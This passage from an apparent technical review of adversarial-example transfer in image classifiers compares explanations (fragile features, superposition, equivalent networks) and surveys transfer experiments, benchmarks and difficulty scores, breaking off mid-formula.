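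To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, made using a ResNet-50, and measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the easiest to fool. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared fragile patterns, but it is a correlation across only five architectures. An architecture could score highly on both measures simply because it processes images much as a ResNet-50 does.

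**Perturbations that don't transfer.** In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, a published reply to this work, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that fool one network but not ten others. These perturbations also failed to fool new networks. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with them. The table gives the results for a perturbation limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

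| Perturbation | Fools the source | Gets the chosen class from a new network | Accuracy after training on the mislabelled images: true classes | Accuracy after the same training: relabelled classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In the last column, a test dog is scored as correct if the network calls it a cat, so the column shows how much the network learned from the visible object. With perturbations that didn't transfer, the network learned almost entirely from the visible object and nothing useful from the perturbation. Even with the standard attack, it followed the visible object more often than the fragile patterns. When Nakkiran limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the network followed the fragile patterns slightly more often than the visible object.

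Adversarial examples can therefore arise without shared patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues replied to Nakkiran that they had never claimed that fragile patterns cause every adversarial example, and that his results strengthen the link with transfer, because the perturbations that don't transfer are the ones a new network learns nothing from. That seems right, but Nakkiran's search removes anything that fools the ten other networks, so it removes whatever those networks have in common, whether it comes from the data or from how they were trained.

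**Learning from another network's mistakes.** Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the mislabelling experiment shows anything specific to perturbations. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, so the second network partly copies it.

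Ilyas and colleagues agreed that copying occurs but argued that it works only because the first network uses patterns that really predict the class. For example, a network might classify a horse on grass as a frog because green backgrounds often appear with frogs, and a second network that learns this pattern will classify some real frogs correctly. Ilyas and colleagues also pointed to Nakkiran's images, which had labels that matched the first network's predictions but taught the second network almost nothing about the true classes. What the second network learns about the true classes therefore depends on the content of the perturbation, not just on whether the labels match the first network's predictions.

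The formal definition is more open to objection than the experiments. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, citing *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), that it would also count a robust pattern, such as the shape of an ear, combined with a fragile one that predicts nothing. They argue that a network couldn't learn to classify normal images from perturbations of that kind, so their experiments must involve more than such combinations. Nakkiran considers the definition empty because every dataset has features that meet it. He also constructed a task that has no fragile patterns in the ordinary sense, in which a network must tell nearly black images from nearly white ones after training on labels of which a tenth are wrong. A simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A deep network trained until it had memorised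 the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image when the pixels changed by 0.01.

### More features than dimensions

A third group of researchers looks for the cause in how networks store information. Here, a feature is a property that a network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If a layer outputs 500 numbers, that space has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. The network can store more than 500 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses those that overlap with it. Interference rarely matters on ordinary inputs, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many interfering features together.

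A small example shows how this produces adversarial examples, and why they may or may not transfer. Suppose an input gives the amount of evidence for each of four classes, A, B, C and D, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Two networks must each compress these four numbers into two. Network 1 stores A and C as opposite directions on one axis, and B and D as opposite directions on a perpendicular axis. Its score for A is therefore the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and its score for B is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. Network 2 puts A opposite D and B opposite C. An attacker changes each amount of evidence by 0.08 to make Network 1 output B.

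| Class | Evidence, before → after | Network 1's score | Network 2's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.34 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 → 0.38 | 0.20 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.30 |
| C | 0.00 → 0.08 | −0.50 → −0.34 | −0.30 → −0.30 |
| D | 0.10 → 0.02 | −0.20 → −0.36 | −0.40 → −0.40 |

A still has the most evidence, but Network 1 now answers B. Half of the attacker's changes are to classes C and D, which seem unrelated to the choice between A and B. In Network 2, the attacker's changes cancel out exactly. The gradients of the two networks' preference for B over A have a cosine of zero, so the first-order formula also predicts no transfer. A network with four dimensions could store the classes without overlap. An attacker could then change its answer only by also changing the correct answer.

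Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a larger version of this task. Because the correct answer is a simple sum, they could recompute it after every perturbation instead of assuming that it hadn't changed. Their network has two linear layers. The first turns the input x into a short list h = W_e x, and the second gives each class c the score w_c · h. To make the network prefer class k to class j, an attacker has to raise (w_k − w_j) · h. A perturbation δ changes this quantity by

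(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a fixed size of δ, this is largest when δ points in the same direction as W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). This optimal perturbation changes the evidence for every class whose stored direction overlaps with w_k − w_j.

Perturbations found by a standard gradient attack matched this prediction closely. The average cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random perturbations, it was about zero. However, a close match is expected in a linear network, because W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j) is itself the input gradient of the difference between the two scores, so an attack that follows gradients should find something close to it.

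The experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues changed the amount or arrangement of superposition are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful adversarial examples. To study transfer, they varied which inputs tended to be active together, because networks tend to store such features in directions that interfere less. They then trained networks from different random starts and tested 45 pairs for each kind of data:

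- With unrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- With inputs linked in pairs, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
- With inputs linked in a ring, so that neighbouring classes were often active together, the arrangements were nearly identical apart from rotation, and 98% transferred.

Rotation makes no difference because the optimal perturbation depends only on the lengths of the stored directions and the angles between them, and rotation changes neither.

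The 98% comes from very small networks on an artificial task. For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues tested whether overlap in the final layer predicts how an attack changes the scores of classes other than the original and target classes. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions and 0.16 with ten dimensions. The two-dimensional network was also less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%. They got a similar effect without a narrow layer by heavily penalising large weights, which compressed most of the network's activity from 29 dimensions to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition therefore matters a lot in heavily compressed networks and may matter much less in others. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient for adversarial examples, but do not claim that it is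 necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that adversarial examples may be mainly caused by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They can't control superposition directly in a real image network, so their evidence there is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break a layer's activity into individual features. The autoencoders reconstructed a ResNet-18's activity more accurately when it had been trained to resist attacks, as one would expect if such training reduced superposition. Images altered by a multi-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the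 network's last stage, but a one-step attack had almost no effect on that number.

Evidence from single neurons is also relevant to the premise but doesn't settle it. Gorton and Lewis note that networks trained on adversarial examples have neurons that correspond more closely to concepts people recognise. They suggest this is because a neuron can represent a single concept when there is no superposition. But finding that each neuron represents only one concept wouldn't rule out superposition, because a layer often has more neurons than the vector it passes on has dimensions, so the neurons' outputs can still overlap.

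### Same function, different internals

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, asked whether transfer requires two networks to represent images in the same way. They show that it doesn't, as long as the attacker changes the input. Suppose a network turns an input x into a list of H internal numbers, φ(x), and then computes its output as f(x) = w · φ(x). A second network uses transformed versions of both parts, where Q is any invertible matrix:

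φ′(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w′ = Qᵀw

The two transformations cancel, so the networks give the same output for every input. This includes perturbed inputs:

w′ · φ′(x + δ) = w · QQ⁻¹φ(x + δ) = w · φ(x + δ)

An input perturbation therefore has exactly the same effect on both. Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal numbers instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output is

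w′ · (φ′(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · Qδ

so it changes by w · Qδ. The two changes are equal only if Q happens to preserve the effect of δ on the output. If Q turns the internal numbers by 90 degrees, for instance, a change that has the largest possible effect on the first network may have none on the second.

Gupta and colleagues also calculated how much an attack affects the second network when Q is a random rotation (or reflection) and the attacker makes the internal change that most damages the first network. The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages 0, with a variance of 1/H, and the second network's output is equally likely to move in the harmful direction or the opposite one. With 512 internal numbers, the fraction is typically about 0.04 in size, and the chance that it exceeds 0.2 in either direction is below 1 in 10,000.

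The first half of this proof follows directly from its assumption, since networks that give the same output for every input must fail on the same inputs. Real networks only approximate each other, and the proof doesn't show how similar they are on perturbed images, which a theory of transfer has to explain. The proof is useful because it shows that two networks can be very different inside and still share every adversarial example.

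Gupta and colleagues tested the contrast on ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random starts, each trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images from one class and looked for a single perturbation, either of the pixels or of the output of one of four internal layers, that would make a network assign all 20 to another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well or slightly less well on new networks as on the networks used to find them. Perturbations of internal layers rarely worked on new networks, though they occasionally had partial success at the first layer, where networks may not yet have diverged much.

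The result agrees with the theory, but the test was narrow because all ten networks had the same architecture. The limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, which is large compared with the 0.03 that Nakkiran allowed on the same dataset, so the altered pixels may have contained visible traces of the chosen class.

### Where the explanations agree and disagree

Many of these explanations are compatible. The first-order formula describes how a transferred attack works, and the others give reasons why the cosine between the two networks' gradients might be above zero. The gradients may be similar because both networks learned the same fragile texture, and each network may be sensitive to that texture because of how it packs its features. Gupta's proof and Stevinson's result on rotation also use the same algebra, in which a change to the internal coordinates cancels out before it reaches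 the output.

The explanations disagree about what makes transfer fail. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that near-linear networks trained on the same task should have similar weights and so share adversarial examples. In Stevinson's experiment with unrelated inputs, the networks were entirely linear, had learned the same task and were more than 95% accurate, but only 5% of attacks transferred. Linearity and a common task are therefore not enough for transfer when a compressed network has many equally good ways to arrange its features.

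The superposition and fragile-pattern explanations also lead to different predictions about a network that is given more dimensions but the same training data. Adversarial examples should become rarer if superposition is the main cause, but if fragile patterns are, the network should keep using them and remain vulnerable. Stevinson's synthetic networks support the first prediction, but their task had no hidden textures to learn. Ilyas and colleagues instead changed the data, rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training images to keep mainly the patterns used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly resistant network. This supports the fragile-pattern explanation, although the rebuilt images may also have contained fewer features for the network to pack into its dimensions.

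The results of the mislabelling experiment fit both explanations. Gorton and Lewis point out that perturbations that exploit superposition would also contain combinations of useful features, so a new network could learn from them too. A better test would measure transfer while separately varying the fragile patterns in the data and the number of dimensions in the network.

None of these theories by itself shows that networks share naturally hard inputs. The first-order formula describes how much a perturbation raises the loss, not which unaltered images had a high loss to begin with. Suppose two classifiers compute the same score for how cat-like an image is, but one answers "cat" above 0.4 and the other above 0.6. Their gradients point in the same direction for every image, and a perturbation that lowers a cat's score far enough fools both. But on unaltered images of cats and dogs that score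 between 0.4 and 0.6, the first classifier always answers "cat" and the second always answers "dog", so they share no errors in that range.

The fragile-pattern theory comes closest to predicting shared natural errors, because a photograph that lacks a pattern many networks rely on should be hard for all of them, but Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea only with altered images. Networks could also share hard examples for reasons unrelated to adversarial perturbations, such as wrong labels or a tendency to learn simple patterns first.

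## Experiments with perturbations made on one network and tested on another

Researchers test theories of transfer by making perturbations on one network and trying them on others. In most of these experiments, they take several trained networks and a set of test images, perturb each image separately for every network, and run all the altered images through all the networks. The results fill a table with a row for each source network and a column for each target. The diagonal gives the attack's success on the source itself, and the other cells give the transfer rates. Researchers then vary the architecture, the training data, the random starting weights or the training method to see what affects transfer.

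The table below comes from Liu and colleagues, who perturbed 100 photographs on each of five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each number is the percentage of perturbed photographs that the target network misclassified.

| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
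| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |

Transfer between two networks can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Perturbations made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time, while those made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 only 61% of the time.

### Architecture

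In an early study, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested whether transfer extends beyond neural networks. They trained five kinds of classifier on handwritten digits: a neural network, a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), a support vector machine (which keeps its boundary as far as possible from the training examples), a decision tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training images). Perturbations made on the logistic regression fooled the support vector machine 91% of the time and the decision tree 87%. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying at most 38% of any set of altered images. A majority vote among all five classifiers was still wrong on 44% of the images made on the logistic regression.

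These results show that very different kinds of classifier can be fooled by the same adversarial examples, but they don't compare the source classifiers on equal terms. The perturbations made on the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the others, so they were less likely to fool other classifiers.

Liu and colleagues extended the test to larger networks and to photographs. The untargeted perturbations in the table above transferred 61 to 95% of the time, far more often than random noise. But they were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Changes below 2 were enough to fool the network they were made on, but they transferred poorly.

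Targeted perturbations almost never made other networks predict the chosen class. Each source network predicted that class for all 100 photographs altered to fool it, but the other networks did so for only 0 to 4 of them. Even when Liu and colleagues counted the chosen class anywhere in a network's top five predictions, the highest rate was 10%. The networks misclassified the same altered photographs, but usually as different classes.

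The networks still had some targeted weaknesses in common. When Liu and colleagues made somewhat larger perturbations, each on four networks together, the fifth network predicted the chosen class 11 to 46% of the time. Perturbations made on a single network had apparently relied too much on details that the others lacked.

The three ResNets in this experiment share a design and differ mainly in depth, but perturbations made on one ResNet fooled the others no more often than perturbations made on VGG-16 did. ResNet-50 misclassified 83 of the photographs altered using VGG-16, and 82 and 79 of those altered using the two deeper ResNets. These differences are too small to be meaningful with only 100 photographs.

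More recent experiments do find an advantage for related architectures, especially when the alternatives are very different. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet or VGG, applies the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, perturbations made on ResNet-50 fooled other convolutional networks far more often than they fooled a plain vision transformer. With one strong attack, three convolutional networks misclassified 82 to 85% of the altered photographs, and the plain transformer misclassified 46%. Swin and Visformer, two transformers that process images more locally and so are more like convolutional networks, misclassified 71% and 73%.

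Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers, altering photographs on a small network and testing them on a larger one. The accuracy of ViT-Base, a large transformer, fell from 84% to 53% on photographs altered on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and to 34% on those altered on a smaller transformer. The accuracy of DenseNet-201, a larger relative of DenseNet-121, fell from 75% to 34% on photographs altered on the small transformer and to 8% on those altered on DenseNet-121. Both large networks were therefore more vulnerable to perturbations from their own kind of network, although perturbations from the other kind still lowered their accuracy by 31 and 41 percentage points.

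### Training data and random starts

Networks with the same architecture can differ because they learned from different examples or started from different random weights. Papernot and colleagues varied the examples. They divided 50,000 digit images into five sets with no images in common and trained one classifier of each kind they studied on each set. Perturbations transferred between the logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between the neural networks at least 49% of the time.

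These rates are much higher than the 5 to 8% that Szegedy and colleagues found for their smallest perturbations when the networks were trained on separate halves of the data. But Papernot and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, several times as large as those perturbations. They also didn't measure transfer between neural networks trained on the same images, so their results don't show how much the change of training data reduced transfer.

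Adversarial examples probably transfer so well between logistic regressions because the models learn nearly the same weights from any reasonable sample. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions that were trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s and learned similar patterns of weights. Their input gradients, and therefore their adversarial examples, must be similar too. A deep network has many more ways to fit the same data, so its final weights depend much more on its initial ones.

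He, Lou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, measured the effect of the random start by separating a perturbation into two parts. They worked with the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 repeatedly from different starts. The separation has three steps:

1. Make a perturbation on one copy of the network.
2. Make a second perturbation on the average of nine other copies. Anything specific to one random start should mostly cancel out, leaving what the copies share.
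3. Remove from the first perturbation the component that points in the direction of the second. What remains is specific to the first copy.

They then tested all three perturbations on five new copies.

| Perturbation | Fools the first copy | Fools new copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 46.7% |
| Shared part | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| Part specific to the first copy | 60.2% | 20.3% |

The specific part worked almost as well as the original on the first copy but less than half as well on new ones. Even the 20.3% measured with ten copies may be too high, because the separation was imperfect. With three copies, the figure was 29.2%, which suggests that using more than ten would lower it further.

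He and colleagues also report that the specific component of the original perturbation was, on average, about 3.4 times as long as the shared one. Because the two components are at right angles, the cosine between the original perturbation and the shared direction was only about 0.28. Most of an ordinary perturbation was therefore specific to one set of weights, but removing the small shared component more than halved the transfer rate. This agrees well with the first-order theory, in which even a modest cosine allows some transfer.

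In a second experiment, they divided the shared part again, into a component specific to one architecture and a component that works on all four architectures tested. The architecture-specific component fooled new copies of the same architecture 37 to 45% of the time and other architectures 26 to 30% of the time. The general component fooled both groups about equally often, 55 to 64% of the time.

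He and colleagues call the general component "data-dependent", but they trained every network on the same training set. The component could therefore also reflect what the four architectures have in common, since all are convolutional, or how the networks were trained. To attribute it to the data, they would have had to compare networks trained on different training sets. They also trained each network for only ten passes through the images, so the proportions may differ in fully trained networks.

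### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If a network had only one direction of weakness at each image, another network would be unlikely to share it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated how many perpendicular directions can fool a network. Let g be its input gradient. Suppose that a perturbation succeeds if it has at least a fraction α of the effect of an equally long step along g. To a first approximation, its direction must then have a cosine of at least α with g. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so k directions can succeed only if

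kα² ≤ 1, or k ≤ 1/α²

For example, if a fifth of the full effect is enough, there are up to 25 such directions. Images far from the boundary need a larger fraction, so they have fewer of these directions.

Tramèr and colleagues compared two fully connected digit networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They found an average of 44 directions in which a perturbation fooled the source network, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the source's directions fooled the target 89% of the time, so the two networks shared a region of failures around each image. Two convolutional networks shared much less, with about 15 directions that fooled the source and only about two of those that also fooled the target.

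They also measured how far an image has to move before a model changes its answer. For most pairs of models they compared, the distance from an image to the source model's boundary was larger than the gap between the source's and target's boundaries in that direction, so a perturbation that goes a little beyond the source's boundary will usually cross the target's too. Training the target to resist attacks widened the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63, but the source's boundary was 1.64 away from the image. The perturbations they used had length 5, which was more than enough to cross both boundaries.

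Liu and colleagues found that the input gradients of their five ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, with cosines close to zero. This still fits this picture, because by the first-order formula a small cosine only means that a perturbation has to be much larger to transfer. The perturbations that transferred well in their experiment were more than ten times as large as the ones needed to fool the source network.

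For one photograph of an anemone fish, they also mapped each network's predictions as the image changed along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction. The five networks' boundaries around the correctly classified region lay close together. Along the gradient, all three ResNets first changed their answer to "orange", but farther from the original photograph the networks gave different wrong classes. These results fit the high untargeted rates and the low targeted ones, though they come from only one image.

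Networks can share weaknesses that come directly from the data. Tramèr and colleagues perturbed images of 3s and 7s without using any network. They moved each image a fixed distance in the direction from the average image of its own digit to the average image of the other. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the digits apart fell from 98% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from almost 100% to 76%. People could still read the digits, although some images contained a faint trace of the other digit.

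Tramèr and colleagues then built a dataset on which two models were accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples but shared none. They chose a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. With this change, the sign of the two pixels' product always identified the digit.

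The quadratic model learned to use this product, but the linear model could not represent it and kept using the shape of the digit. Ordinary perturbations then fooled only the linear model, and reversing the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. Fooling both required both changes. The example is artificial, but it proves that two models can learn the same task accurately and both be easy to fool without perturbations transferring between them. Transfer depends on whether the models use the same patterns, as the fragile-pattern explanation predicts.

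### Sources trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, engineers perturb a network's training images at each step but keep the correct labels, which makes the network harder to fool. Experiments have found that networks trained this way are good sources of perturbations that fool other networks, even though they are hard to fool themselves.

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) perturbed 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong class, using versions of ResNet-50 trained to withstand perturbations of different sizes. They then counted how often other networks predicted the chosen class. The column headings give the total size of the perturbations used in training.

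| Target | Ordinary source (0) | Slightly resistant source (0.1) | More resistant source (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP was trained to match images with captions rather than to sort them into ImageNet's classes. Perturbations made on a slightly resistant network still transferred to it 28 times as often as those made on an ordinary one. Perturbations made on the ordinary network also transferred much less often to the second version of its own architecture than to DenseNet-121, so a shared architecture name does not reliably predict transfer.

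For convolutional targets, transfer was highest from the slightly resistant source and declined as the source became more resistant. Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly resistant network uses patterns that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A highly resistant network does not use many of the fragile patterns that ordinary networks use, so perturbations made on it do not change those patterns. Their results for resistant targets support this explanation. Perturbations from ordinary sources failed on these targets, and transfer rose substantially as the source became more resistant.

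All of their sources were ResNet-50s. Awad and colleagues used untargeted perturbations to test whether the effect holds for other architectures. Their sources were four small networks (three convolutional networks and a transformer) and their targets were eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The last column of the table is the loss in accuracy divided by the accuracy on unaltered photographs.

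| Source | Target | Target's accuracy, unaltered | Target's accuracy, altered | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Resistant | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Ordinary | Resistant | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Resistant | Resistant | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

Resistant sources were better on average against both kinds of target. Their advantage was very large against resistant targets but only 6 points of accuracy against ordinary targets, where the source's architecture made a much larger difference. For example, ordinary EfficientNet-B0 sources reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 23%, while ordinary MobileNetV2 sources reduced it only to 40%.

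The effect depends partly on architecture, although Awad and colleagues describe it as independent of architecture. When the target was an ordinary network from the same family as the source, an ordinary source often did better than a resistant one. Perturbations made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced DenseNet-201 to 8% accuracy, compared with 12% for those made on a resistant DenseNet-121. With the small transformer as the source and ViT-Base as the target, the figures were 34% and 39%. An attacker who knows the target's family can exploit weaknesses specific to that family, and adversarial training seems to remove some of these from the source.

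To explain the general advantage, Awad and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced the networks' predictions. In a picture of an ostrich, a resistant DenseNet relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on the texture of the feathers and patches of background. If most networks use the animal's shape, a perturbation that disrupts that shape should transfer widely. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few example images.

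It also suggests a less interesting reason for the high transfer rates. Perturbations that disrupt the visible shape of an object may make the image harder for any classifier, including a person. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, eight times the limit used in adversarial training, and did not check how well people could classify the altered photographs. They also downloaded the ordinary networks but trained the resistant ones themselves, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

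### Similarity as a predictor

If transfer depends on what two networks have in common, a measure of their similarity might predict it. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested this on 20 convolutional networks and 14 types of attack. It measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which scores two layers as more alike when the same pairs of images produce similar activations in both. Averaged over layers, the similarity between two networks ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, where 1 means identical.

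They found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer. For a few types of attack, a decision tree that used similarity and the number of layers predicted transfer rates to within one percentage point in up to 96% of cases. For all attacks together, it did worse than guessing the average rate.

This is only weak evidence that similarity doesn't matter. For most attacks, transfer rates hardly varied between networks, so there was little variation for similarity to explain. The rates are also puzzling. Several attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation reached average rates of 92 to 93% on other networks, although attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on the networks used to make them. With one standard gradient attack, targeted perturbations transferred more often than untargeted ones (75% and 46%), the reverse of what other researchers find.

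There are also reasons to expect this kind of similarity to be a poor predictor of transfer. Gupta and colleagues proved that two networks that compute the same function share every adversarial example, even if their internal representations are very different. The similarity between two networks is also a single number, so it can't explain why transfer is often much stronger in one direction than the other.

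### How test settings change the results

Transfer rates from different experiments are hard to compare, even for the same two architectures. The table gives results for perturbations made on ResNet-50 and tested on VGG-16.

| Experiment | Perturbation | Counted as success | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Untargeted, average change of about 23 | Any wrong class | 79% |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Untargeted, basic repeated steps, limit of 16 | Any wrong class | 36.5% |
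| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Untargeted, one of the best methods, limit of 16 | Any wrong class | 87.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Targeted, average change of about 23 | Chosen class | 1% |
| Springer and colleagues | Targeted, standard loss, limit of 16 | Chosen class | 9.6% |
| Springer and colleagues | Targeted, different loss, limit of 16 | Chosen class | 40.0% |
| Springer and colleagues | As above, slightly resistant source | Chosen class | 78.8% |

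The last row suggests that the two networks share many targeted weaknesses and that the attack in the fourth row failed to find them. A low transfer rate is therefore poor evidence that two networks differ, unless several good attacks give the same result.

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared over a hundred attacks to find out how much of their reported progress was real. The tests described here all used the same 1,000 photographs, the same source network (ResNet-50) and the same limit on the size of the change. Some published improvements disappeared under these conditions. An established attack had an average success rate of 38.3% across 13 networks and defences, while four variants of it averaged between 31.4% and 38.3%. The researchers conclude that some earlier studies may have compared methods unfairly.

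They also found that strengthening an attack on the source network can weaken it on others. A single large step along the signs of the gradient fooled the source, ResNet-50, 49% of the time and VGG-16 55% of the time. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but VGG-16 only 37% of the time. Repeated steps probably fit the perturbation more closely to the source's weights, which would increase the network-specific part that He and colleagues isolated.

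Even this benchmark's results can be misleading. The averages include ResNet-50 itself, so they overstate transfer to other networks. One adversarially trained network also had error rates of about 40% under both weak and moderately strong attacks, probably because the success rate includes photographs that the network misclassifies without perturbation. As a result, the network looks more vulnerable than VGG-16 under the weakest attack.

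### Equally accurate networks that are not equally vulnerable

Two equally accurate networks can share few failures if one is much harder to fool than the other. Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, studied networks that replace slow physical simulations. Each network predicts pressure and flow throughout a heat exchanger from 102 inputs, including the temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat at 100 points along a wall. An attack succeeds if it pushes the prediction error above a set limit, since there are no classes to change. Roy and colleagues changed at most ten inputs at a time and kept them within a physically realistic range.

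The researchers compared four designs, all with average errors of 1.3 to 1.5% on unaltered test data, and searched separately for damaging changes to each design's inputs. By changing up to three inputs, they pushed the error above 30% in 94.5% of test cases for one design, but in 13 to 25% for the other three. These figures limit how much transfer is possible, although they don't measure transfer itself. If the search missed few damaging changes, perturbations made on the most vulnerable design could succeed on each of the others in at most about a quarter of cases.

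The designs seem to depend on the inputs in different ways. Roy and colleagues estimate that the most vulnerable one was sensitive to changes in about four directions. Another was sensitive in essentially a single direction, but it builds its predictions from a small set of fixed patterns, which limits the size of its errors. These results come from one physical task and from changes to only a few inputs, so they may not apply to image classifiers.

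### Crafted worst cases and ordinary inputs

None of these experiments shows which ordinary inputs are hard. The attacker looks for the most damaging small change to each image, and a good attack fools the network on almost all of them. In the benchmark, an attack of ten small steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the photographs, which is too many to distinguish easy photographs from hard ones. Many experimenters, including Liu and colleagues, also exclude natural errors by starting with images that every network classifies correctly.

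Besides adversarial directions, Tramèr and colleagues measured how far each digit was from the models' decision boundaries in the direction of the nearest test image of a different class. This comes closer to testing ordinary inputs. The logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units away, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. Different models therefore tended to change their answers at similar points between two real digits. But those points are blends of two images, which no one would write by hand, and the distances are averages, so they don't show whether the models make mistakes on the same handwritten digits.

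## Comparisons of naturally hard images across networks

Researchers test whether the same unaltered images are hard for different networks by training several networks on one task, scoring how hard each image is for each network, and comparing the scores.

### How difficulty scores work

Many scores come from a record of whether the network classifies each image correctly after each epoch (one pass through the training set). The table gives invented records for three images over eight epochs.

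| Image | Epochs 1 to 8 (✓ = correct) | Learned for good | Times forgotten | Epochs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Epoch 2 | 0 | 7 of 8 |
| B | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ | Epoch 6 | 2 | 5 of 8 |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ | Epoch 7 | 0 | 2 of 8 |

B and C are both harder than A, but which is hardest depends on the score. The network learned C last but never forgot it, while it learned B a little sooner and forgot it twice.

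Other scores use the size of the error at one early point in training, so that engineers can discard easy images before training has cost much. Early error, also known as EL2N, is

‖p − y‖

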